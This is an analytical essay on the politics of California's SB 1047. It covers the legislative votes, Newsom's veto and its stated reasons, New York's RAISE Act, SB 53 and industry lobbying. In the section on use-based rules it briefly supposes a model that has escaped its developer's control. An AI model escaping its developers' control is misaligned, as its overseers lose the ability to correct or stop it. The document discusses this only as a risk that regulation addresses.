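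If the protocol left the question open, the company would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. It would not have had to prove that the model was safe, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Guide to SB 1047*, but inconclusive tests would not have excused it. A reasonable developer facing a possible mass-casualty weapon would probably pay for another month of testing if that might settle the question. It might offer the model only through its own servers, with filters on questions about biology and a way to cut off users. Publishing the weights would be much harder to defend, since nobody could recall them if the worried biologists were right.

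If the company went ahead with the release, it would have had to keep the test records, install its safeguards and, within 30 days after release, file its statement. That statement would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough.

No official would have had to approve the release, and the attorney general might have learned about the tests only after the model was on sale, unless an employee raised the alarm sooner. The attorney general could then have demanded the full protocol and asked a court to block the release on the ground that the risk was unreasonable. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls high but reachable. The harm from a biological weapon would certainly be irreparable. It would have been harder to show that the release was wrongful when the company's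 own experts were divided, and the attorney general might well have lost.

Under the February version, the same test results would have had a more definite consequence. The company could not have reasonably excluded a hazardous capability, so it could not have certified the model and would have had to take all the listed precautions. It could still have released the model if it judged that no unreasonable risk remained.

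### Mild and severe readings

Supporters generally described the bill as mild. Senator Scott Wiener's office called it "a light touch, commonsense measure" in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The law professor Lawrence Lessig titled an article *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill "does remarkably little", listing a safety plan, protection for whistleblowers, and lawsuits if a careless company's model causes a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI thought an earlier version was too weak. It wanted companies to pay for catastrophes even if the attorney general could not prove that their safety plans were inadequate.

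Opponents saw the bill as a serious threat to the industry. By mid-August, eight members of Congress were warning that it posed unnecessary risks to California's economy, according to Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. Critics cited in Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for other people's modifications. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Guide to SB 1047* objected to letting one state's law block any frontier model in the country, and suspected that "other grave harms" could be interpreted to cover almost anything.

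The mild reading is right about the routine requirements. A company that already tested and secured its models and published a safety policy would mainly have had to add an audit and some paperwork. The reading is less convincing about the ban on release, which Aaronson's short list leaves out. Fears that the attorney general could veto a model were exaggerated, because he would have had to persuade a judge, and "other grave harms" had to be as severe as the listed ones. But most leading developers are in California, so an injunction there could have kept a model from customers everywhere. The amendments also only partly answered a valid objection from open-source critics. Someone who cheaply fine-tuned a model would have had no duties under the bill, but the original developer, before publishing the weights, would still have had to consider what others might do with them.

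On the scale of restraint, the final bill ranks above a shutdown requirement and just below full blocking power. It banned dangerous releases and let a court enforce the ban in advance, but no official could stop a model unilaterally. The ban weakens the premise that SB 1047 required little. The pessimist's fourth premise, that stopping a profitable model demands far more than anything in the bill, also needs qualifying. Stopping one would be a harder decision than passing a law that allows it, but both houses of California's legislature had voted to let a court do so.

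## Legislative votes and the governor's veto

California's legislature passed a bill that would have let a court stop the release of a dangerous model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The following year, New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban on release, and Governor Hochul negotiated the ban's removal before signing. The roll calls only partly support the conclusion these two cases suggest, that legislatures want restraint and governors block it.

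### The roll calls on SB 1047

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists the other seven senators as absent or not voting. The Senate then had 32 Democrats and 8 Republicans, so the totals are consistent with every Democrat voting yes, one Republican voting no and seven Republicans abstaining, though they don't prove it. Republicans had already abstained in committee. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), all nine Democrats on the first committee voted yes on 2 April and both Republicans abstained. Both Republicans on the appropriations committee also abstained on 16 May. It is therefore doubtful that the Senate vote was "an overwhelming bipartisan endorsement", as the advocacy site California Compute calls it.

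Abstaining matters more in California than in many legislatures because a bill needs a majority of all the seats in a house, 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, however many members vote. An abstention therefore hurts a bill as much as a no vote, but the member avoids going on record against it.

The Assembly voted on 28 August. Fortune (2024) reported the result as 41–9, while the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) is 48–16. The counts probably differ because Assembly members may add their votes later the same day if the outcome stays the same. If so, the bill passed with the minimum of 41 votes, and another 14 members, seven on each side, added theirs afterward.

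The journal lists members by name. Sorted by party, the votes were:

| | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (62) | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans (17) | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Total (79, with one seat vacant) | 48 | 16 | 15 |

Two of the 15 members who did not vote on SB 1047 were on leave because of illness. The other 13 voted on the next bill, a product-safety measure that passed 77–0, so most of the abstentions were probably deliberate.

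The Assembly had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes on 29 August. LegiScan's *Comments* (2024) shows an early count of 29–9, and the California Legislature's final figure is 30–9. One Democratic senator had switched to the Republican Party that month, leaving 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans. The totals again match a party-line vote, this time with the Republicans voting no instead of abstaining.

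Opposition grew as the bill moved forward. It passed Senate committees 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0, and Assembly committees 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, voted yes in committee in June, according to Open States, and no on the floor in August. The August amendments had mostly weakened the bill, so legislators were evidently responding to something besides its strictness, such as the public campaign against it, which had grown much louder by then.

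These margins look less impressive beside those of other bills. Most California bills pass their first house. Senators introduced 891 bills in 2023, and the Senate passed 659, or 74%, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024). On the day the Assembly passed SB 1047 with 48 votes, about thirty other bills in the journal received between 52 and 77, so SB 1047 was one of the more contested bills that day despite its solid majority.

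### Why the legislature did not override the veto

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. In the last votes on SB 1047, support was three votes above that threshold in the Senate and six below it in the Assembly.

Supporters might have closed the six-vote gap in the Assembly. Democrats held 62 seats, and nine of their members had not voted. If six of those nine had joined the original 48, the Assembly would have reached 54 without anyone changing a no vote. But most of the nine had avoided voting for the bill in August, and six of them would now have had to openly defy a governor from their own party. Supporters would also have had to keep all 48 original votes, including those of any members who had backed the bill only because they expected a veto.

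No one in California's legislature tried to override Newsom's veto of SB 1047. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, with consideration of the veto still pending. At the time, the legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since around 1980.

The calendar is one obstacle to overriding a veto. The legislature passes hundreds of bills in the last weeks of its session, and the governor decides on most of them after members have gone home. In 2024 the legislature finished its regular work on 31 August, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. The state constitution lets the houses vote on vetoed bills after their normal deadline, but members would have had to return during an election campaign, before the session expired on 30 November.

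Legislators also have to keep working with the governor. He can strike individual items from the budget, he appoints people to hundreds of posts, and he will decide on every bill they pass the following year. The leaders of each house control whether an override comes to a vote, and they negotiate with him on other matters. For a member who cares about AI safety, drafting a bill the governor might sign is usually more promising than attacking him over one he has rejected. Senator Wiener did this in 2025 with SB 53.

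The lack of an override is therefore weak evidence that legislators did not care about SB 1047, since they had also let hundreds of other vetoes stand, on every subject. It does show that their support had a limit, because a legislature determined to enact the bill could at least have forced an override vote.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by much wider margins, 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. By Mowshowitz's count, Assembly Democrats voted 95–0 for the bill and Assembly Republicans 24–22, and the only senator to vote against it was a Democrat. Overriding a veto in New York requires 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members, and the bill passed both houses with more votes than that.

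The version of the RAISE Act that reached Governor Hochul banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against that risk. Her office reportedly proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. After negotiations, she signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early the next year.

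Hochul's rewrite removed the ban on release. It also replaced the general duty to install safeguards with a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. It cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and added a dedicated office to oversee developers.

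Hochul signed New York's bill and Newsom vetoed California's, but neither state ended up with a ban on releasing an unsafe model. The outcomes differed partly because New York's custom of chapter amendments let Hochul negotiate the text after the legislature had passed it, whereas Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had not offered his criticisms "when there was time to make changes to the bill". Under New York's procedure, Newsom might well have signed a stripped-down SB 1047 in 2024, and pessimists about government restraint of AI would then have had no veto to cite.

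### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of such situations in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. California has three for an ordinary bill: the Senate, the Assembly and the governor. The two houses can override the governor's veto by a two-thirds vote in each, but they almost never do, so he is a veto player in practice.

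Adding veto players can make change harder but never easier, because every one of them must prefer the new law to the existing policy. How much harder depends on what they want. Suppose strictness is measured from 0, meaning no regulation, to 10, and current law is at 0. The Senate's ideal is 5, the Assembly's is 4 and the governor's is 2, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. The governor will then accept anything below 4, since 3.9 is closer to 2 than 0 is. The Assembly will accept anything below 8, and the Senate anything below 10.

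In this example, the governor vetoes a bill at 6 after both houses pass it, while a bill at 3 becomes law. The numbers are invented, but the outcomes resemble those of SB 1047 and SB 53. Abolishing one of the houses would not change which bills become law, because the governor has the strictest limit. Tsebelis calls this absorption, meaning that a veto player adds no further obstacle if the others already rule out everything it would reject.

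The example also shows why a veto is a poor guide to what happens after a disaster. If an AI incident moved the governor's ideal from 2 to 4, he would accept anything below 8, and the bill at 6 would pass. He would only have to prefer the bill to doing nothing, even if he still wanted a less strict law than the Senate did. A fairly small change in one official's views can therefore change the law a great deal when that official is the main obstacle.

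The theory still gives pessimists some support. Governments with many veto players respond slowly, and the laws they do pass tend to suit the least willing participant. A federal statute needs the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and most bills also need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. But a law is also hard to repeal once it exists, since repeal takes just as many agreements. The theory also mainly concerns making law, and an official who already has the power to halt a model may be able to use it without asking a legislature. Under SB 1047, stopping a release would have required the attorney general and a judge. Passing the bill required three veto players to agree, and the last of them, the governor, vetoed it.

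### Do legislatures want restraint and governors block it?

The two bills that banned unsafe releases fit the claim well, because in both states large legislative majorities accepted the ban and the governor prevented it from becoming law. California's legislators had also considered the ban's wording. When SB 1047 reached the Assembly, it required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) points out that this arguably required developers only to try their best. The committee proposed a plain prohibition instead.

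An earlier version of SB 1047 would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This would have been close to a licensing system, with private auditors issuing the licenses. A legislative committee approved the bill 8–0, with three Republicans abstaining. The final version still prohibited unsafe releases, but it required only a yearly audit and let developers release models without a certificate.

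Legislators who expected a veto may have voted for a stronger bill than they wanted, since they did not expect it to take effect. This explanation is hard to rule out for New York, where the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously and members knew that governors often rewrite bills before signing them. It fits California's Assembly less well. If a yes vote had carried no political risk, more than 48 members would probably have cast one, and 13 members who were present would have had less reason not to vote. Members also could not be sure of a veto, since Newsom was still describing himself as undecided on 17 September, almost three weeks after the vote, according to California Compute.

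Newsom vetoed about 16% of the bills that reached him in 2024, nearly 190 in all, and about 15% in 2023. He vetoed bills even when they had passed by wide margins. On the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, it also voted 56–0 for SB 1432, which would have given hospitals more time to meet earthquake standards, and Newsom vetoed both. Vetoes of popular bills were thus fairly common in California, so the veto of SB 1047 does not by itself show any special reluctance to regulate AI.

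But most bills a governor signs are minor and have no powerful opponents, unlike SB 1047. The prediction markets that Alexander cited gave SB 1047 a 33% chance of success, which implies that traders thought failure about four times as likely as Newsom's general veto rate would suggest. That rate makes the veto look less like a rejection of AI regulation as a whole, but not routine.

Governors have reasons to be more cautious than legislators about restricting AI. A member of the Assembly represents one of 80 districts and shares responsibility for a law with everyone else who voted for it. A governor answers for the whole state's economy, and California's budget depends heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom are paid partly in technology shares. Newsom was also widely expected to run for president, which gave him a reason to care about donors and voters outside California.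 But after an accident, the same position can push a governor to support regulation, because the public would blame him for vetoing a law that might have prevented it.

Legislatures also block bills, usually with less publicity. In California, appropriations committees put many bills that would cost the government money on a "suspense file" and later decide in a batch which ones may proceed. Holding a bill there kills it without a vote by the full house. Committees in both houses put SB 1047 on the file and later released it. The Senate Appropriations Committee held a 2023 bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence on the file, according to a Senate analysis of SB 1047 that CalMatters reproduces. That bill would not have restrained frontier models, but it shows why comparing floor votes with vetoes makes legislatures look more willing to regulate than they are. Every veto is public,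 while bills that legislators dislike rarely reach a floor vote.

Governors do not always resist. Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law and Newsom signed SB 53, though both bills were milder than SB 1047 because neither banned the release of a model. The size of a majority is a poor measure of how much restraint legislators will accept, since the New York Senate was almost as united behind a ban on unsafe releases as the Illinois House was behind annual audits. Margins are more useful for judging whether a legislature could have overridden a veto. The California Assembly would have needed at least six more votes to override Newsom's. New York's legislature had enough votes in both houses to override a veto of the ban, but agreed to drop it.

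## Newsom's stated reasons for the veto

In his three-page veto letter to the California Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote mostly about which models SB 1047 covered and how much evidence supported the bill. The letter does not mention the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement, lawsuits by the attorney general or the effect on open-source developers, although these were among the things opponents disliked most.

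### The objections and the concessions

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. SB 1047 covered models based on computing power and cost, but he thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He argued that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model doing trivial work would face strict standards. Finally, he wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", which seems to mean a study of how AI systems and their abilities are developing.

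Newsom spent about a third of his veto letter agreeing with the bill's supporters. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in addressing national security risks. He wrote that developers' safety protocols were necessary and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". SB 1047 would have come close to doing both, by requiring a safety protocol and punishing developers whose violations caused harm. These statements are inconsistent with reading the veto as a decision to leave frontier AI alone.

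### Size as a measure of danger

The objection to regulating models by size had some merit, because compute is a crude measure of danger. It looked cruder still after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built relatively cheaply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites R1 as a sign that developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. It advises against using training compute as the only test of which models a law covers.

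Newsom presented a choice between regulating by size and regulating by "actual risks", but SB 1047 did some of both. Its compute threshold determined which developers had to test their models, while whether they could release a model depended on the risk. Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, think compute thresholds work best when used in roughly this way.

Relying on risk alone would also have been impractical. SB 1047 required developers to have security measures and a way to shut the model down in place before training began, so these requirements could not have depended on test results that came months later.

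Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models, although adding them was the obvious remedy if the bill's fault was leaving them out. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thought there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as making it easy for startups to enter the market. He also quotes the researcher Michael Cohen, who suggested that California could have begun with the largest models and extended the law later.

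Some supporters of the veto also seem to have understood it differently from how Newsom explained it in his letter. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia". Yet in the letter, Newsom criticizes SB 1047 for applying only to the most expensive models, which few small entrepreneurs or academics could afford to train.

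Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies to any law that covers only part of a problem, including most of the 17 AI bills he signed that month. It would justify a veto if a partial law were likely to stop the legislature from passing a fuller one, but Newsom offered no evidence of that.

### Rules based on use

A hospital's small diagnostic model can do more harm than a huge model that answers questions about parcel deliveries. Newsom's objection is reasonable for mistakes, bias and breaches of privacy, where it makes sense to regulate the hospital's use of the model. But rules on use will not prevent the critical harms that SB 1047 targeted, because they will not stop someone from using a model to build a biological weapon, or stop a model that has escaped its developer's control.

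Mowshowitz argues that a capable general model can be turned to almost any purpose once it is public, and that a developer that publishes the weights cannot control what people do with them. In his view, a law aimed at a model's capabilities therefore cannot sort models by use, because the dangerous use may be one that nobody intended. He also disputes that the bill put strict standards on "basic functions". The bill required developers to assess whether a model was safe to release, and a company that merely used a released model to answer customers' questions would not have had to do so.

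Use-based rules could also have been more burdensome than SB 1047. Ball cited an earlier Newsom order that required California's contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and thought this was no way to run an economy. Such a requirement falls on every business that uses AI, whereas SB 1047 would have applied mainly to a handful of developers.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that suits the law's purpose. A threshold based on test results suits a law against deliberate misuse, while one based on the number of users or the type of use suits a law against widespread social harm. In his veto letter, Newsom judged SB 1047, which was written to prevent deliberate misuse, by a standard suited to a law against widespread social harm.

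### Evidence before regulation

Newsom wanted to act before a catastrophe but also to base his actions on evidence, which is hard when most people would find only a catastrophe convincing. Twelve days before the veto, he said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that the issue was whether AI would make this easier. In a statement from his office, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

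He was right that eminent scientists supported the bill, but their support is not data. In 2024 there was little direct evidence that any model could help a novice build a weapon. The better reply is that SB 1047's testing and reporting duties would have produced evidence, so the government would not have had to depend on what companies chose to publish. This does not answer an opponent who would accept the testing and reporting but not the ban on release, though Newsom did not ask in his letter for the two to be separated.

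Newsom also wanted the law to keep pace with the technology. The bill's yearly revision of the compute threshold would have only partly achieved this.

### What Newsom said about the industry

Newsom had been much franker about money in public. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference, on 17 September 2024. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) also reports his warning that a few years of signing the wrong bills could seriously damage California's competitiveness. Fortune (2024) quotes him on the bill's "outsized impact" and the chilling effect he feared, particularly on open-source developers.

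Economic worries barely appear in Newsom's veto letter. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but followed the figure with a sentence about his responsibility to regulate them. His only direct economic argument was a remark that the bill might curtail innovation. When he signed SB 53 a year later, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) gave the same figure in support of that law, so the concentration of companies is evidently compatible with either vetoing or signing a bill.

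The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Newsom also said the bill had "created its own weather system", and that the outcome of a bill like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was". In the same article, Lorena Gonzalez, leader of the California Labor Federation, said Newsom thought even smart regulation got in the way of moving fast. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, replied that a healthy technology sector helps pay for California's social programs. If Newsom was not just joking about the last caller, he was less decided than his letter or his critics suggest.

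### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help California work out its "guardrails" for AI. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) identifies them as Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Newsom also signed a bill that day that required California's emergency services agency to study AI threats to infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties, but put no limit on developers.

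Li was a contentious choice. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup. Mowshowitz took her appointment as a sign that California would now regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

He turned out to be wrong about this. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued its final report on 17 June. Outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, both supporters of SB 1047. The report focuses on the developers of frontier models and makes four main recommendations, but it takes no position on any bill.

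- **Transparency:** Developers should disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average score for openness about reducing risks was 31%.
- **Outside assessment:** Independent researchers should be able to test models without companies banning or suing them.
- **Whistleblowers:** Legislators should consider protecting people who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no law, and weigh whether to include contractors.
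- **Incident reports:** Developers should have to report a narrow set of harms at first, with users free to report voluntarily.

SB 1047 contained versions of most of these, including the wider protection for whistleblowers. After nine months, the inquiry Newsom had asked for supported much of what he had vetoed, though the group did not recommend the bill's strictest provision, a ban on releasing dangerous models.

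Bommasani and colleagues also argue that governments should use forecasts, simulations and historical cases as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. They warn that the chance to set rules early may not last. The internet's designers neglected security while it was a small government project, and the weaknesses were very hard to remove once it had become a commercial network.

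Within a year of the veto, the evidence of danger had grown. By the group's account, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and OpenAI expected that its models could soon give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them. Most of these findings came from companies' own tests, and no model had yet caused a disaster, but they concerned the same dangers as SB 1047.

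### Reasons and motives

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, allows a partial test of whether he vetoed the earlier bill because of its design or to protect the industry. If the design was his reason, he should have been willing to sign a better-designed bill that was just as strict, but if he was protecting the industry, he would sign only a weaker bill, whether or not the design had improved.

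| Objection in the veto message | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Applies only to the largest models | Still uses a compute threshold |
| Ignores how a system is used | Still does not sort models by use |
| Lacks a basis in evidence | Draws on the expert group's report |
| May not keep pace with the technology | California's Department of Technology recommends updates every year |

SB 53 did not address the two objections that Newsom had discussed at greatest length. It is narrower than SB 1047 in one respect, because its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Policy Press. The expert group had advised against thresholds based on company size. If SB 1047 risked giving the public a false sense of security by overlooking small models, SB 53 carries the same risk. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) instead praised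 the law for strengthening California's ability to monitor AI systems and respond to critical safety incidents.

SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047. It is a transparency law and does not ban the release of models. Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that Wiener himself contrasted SB 53, which relies on transparency, with SB 1047, which imposed liability. This difference fits the economic explanation for the veto better than the objections about size and use.

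Newsom could still have been sincere in those objections. A crude threshold does less damage when crossing it only requires a developer to publish a document, so someone could reject it in a strict law and tolerate it in a mild one. The objection about evidence is also consistent with his signing SB 53, since he asked for a report, received one and signed a bill based on it. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how he rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 around the group's recommendations. But SB 53 was both better researched and weaker than SB 1047, so its signing cannot show which difference mattered more. A bill that was based on the report and kept the release ban would have been a much better test, but the legislature never sent Newsom one in 2025.

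Newsom's handling of other bills suggests that he either thought amendments could not fix SB 1047 or did not much want any version of it. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend as SB 1047, he said the legislature had not accepted amendments he had offered. Wiener says he got no such input on SB 1047, but in 2025 he thanked the administration for helping to refine SB 53. Newsom evidently could negotiate over a bill's design when he wanted to, but he did not do so with SB 1047.

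Newsom also vetoed a bill in 2025 to make companion chatbots safer for children, after technology companies had fought it and threatened to leave California, according to *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025). That bill covered a particular use of AI and a vulnerable group of users, which is much closer to the kind of regulation his 2024 letter recommended.

Newsom has not always sided with the industry. In 2024 he signed limits on "addictive feeds" for children over the opposition of a trade group whose members included Google and Meta. He also signed SB 53 over the opposition of several business groups, although KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic endorsed it and Meta called it a positive step. A few days before signing it, Newsom said, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," according to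 Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025).

The most likely explanation is that Newsom wanted some regulation of frontier AI, thought SB 1047 would cost California too much, and gave reasons that sounded better. Ball seems to have read him correctly at the time. Mowshowitz found nobody else willing to defend the veto letter as sincere, and Ball defended only Newsom's promise to regulate AI later.

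If this explanation is right, the veto gives pessimists some support, because California has more to lose from restraining AI companies as they become more valuable to the state. But a governor who weighs that loss against the danger can also change his mind, as Newsom had by November 2026.

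## Lobbying, investor opposition and campaign money

In letters to California officials in the summer of 2024, companies and investors expressed the same fear as Newsom, that the wrong law would end the state's lead in AI. The companies wrote far more about costs than Newsom did in his veto message, and they got some things about SB 1047 wrong.

### The opponents' arguments

Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a letter in which more than 130 founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The venture capital trade association, NVCA (2024), predicted that the bill would damage the state's economy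 and America's lead in AI.

In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), other trade groups told Newsom that the bill's basic fault was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The signatories included the R Street Institute, TechFreedom and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise questions of national security and competition with China, so the federal government should regulate them and leave the states to deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow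 innovation* (2024). That is nearly true, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to object that a state would be in charge of them.

Wiener could not have satisfied OpenAI or the trade groups with amendments, because SB 1047 would still have been a state law and would still have regulated development. Kwon's preference for federal rules would have been more convincing if Congress had been close to passing any. He said OpenAI supported three federal bills, which concerned a testing institute, education, and computing for researchers. As he described them, none would have put safety duties on developers.

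The most detailed criticism of the bill came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. It argued that existing law already punished people who built weapons or attacked computer networks, so the bill would add costs and almost no protection. It also argued on constitutional grounds that SB 1047 would burden trade between the states and that nothing in the text limited it to developers doing business in California. But the firm predicted that developers would escape the bill by moving away. Both claims could be true if courts refused to apply the law outside California, but that would also remove most of the burden on other states.

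Some opponents had no stake in a frontier developer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the bill would shut out people who build on open-source models. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that Mozilla wanted AI regulation and that California could lead in writing it (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

### The disputed claims

Y Combinator's letter contained the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this a scare tactic. At that stage the bill required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake would not count.

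Andreessen Horowitz conceded a month later that Wiener was "generally correct" about this. It still objected that officers would have to swear to very uncertain estimates, such as how much harm a model might cause, and might fear prosecution for leaving something out. This was a fair criticism of the clause, though a much smaller one than Y Combinator's. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, so Y Combinator's claim had no basis in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

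Wiener was also wrong when he wrote in his letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. In July 2024 the bill still allowed large penalties when nobody had been hurt, and even the final version let the attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

The argument about startups depended on the bill's $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold largely meaningless because many startups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a startup that could spend $100 million on one model would not be a small company, even if it was new.

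The firm also wrote that at least three existing models (GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1) exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. This misapplied the bill, which used that threshold only for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm's figures were for training models from scratch, and the bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

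Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to US export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison is a good argument against relying on a fixed number of operations, but a weaker one against SB 1047, whose cost test would have become harder to meet as computing got cheaper. The firm had a better argument about fine-tuning. It read the bill's text at the time as covering anyone who modified a covered model, however little they spent. The final bill gave people who fine-tuned someone else's model a developer's duties only if they spent more than $10 million.

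Startups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped publishing the models that small ones build on. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so the bill would not have banned open-source AI, although Y Combinator claimed that its shutdown and testing rules might amount to a ban. But developers would have had to consider what strangers might do with a model before publishing it, and some might have decided not to publish. Surman compared this to blaming the producer of raw materials for whatever people make from them.

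Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open models even though the bill was vetoed. It is unclear from this outcome whether the law would have made little difference or put American open models further behind.

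### Anthropic's two letters and Musk's support

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, first withheld its support and then cautiously approved of the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended". The company wanted large developers to publish a safety protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, but did not want the state to decide what the protocol contained. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it.

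Anthropic defended this approach by pointing to its own experience. Its safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that officials with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse and might lock the industry into bad practices. In its letter, Anthropic also argued that developers should be liable for a terrorist's use of their models, even though laptop makers should not be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop. A developer can train a model not to help with an attack, while a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent one. But the proposal relied heavily on liability, which is a weak deterrent to catastrophes.

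Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests in August, including one to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. He also thought the bill's backers had created some of the opposition because they realized too late how badly unnecessary burdens would hurt their cause.

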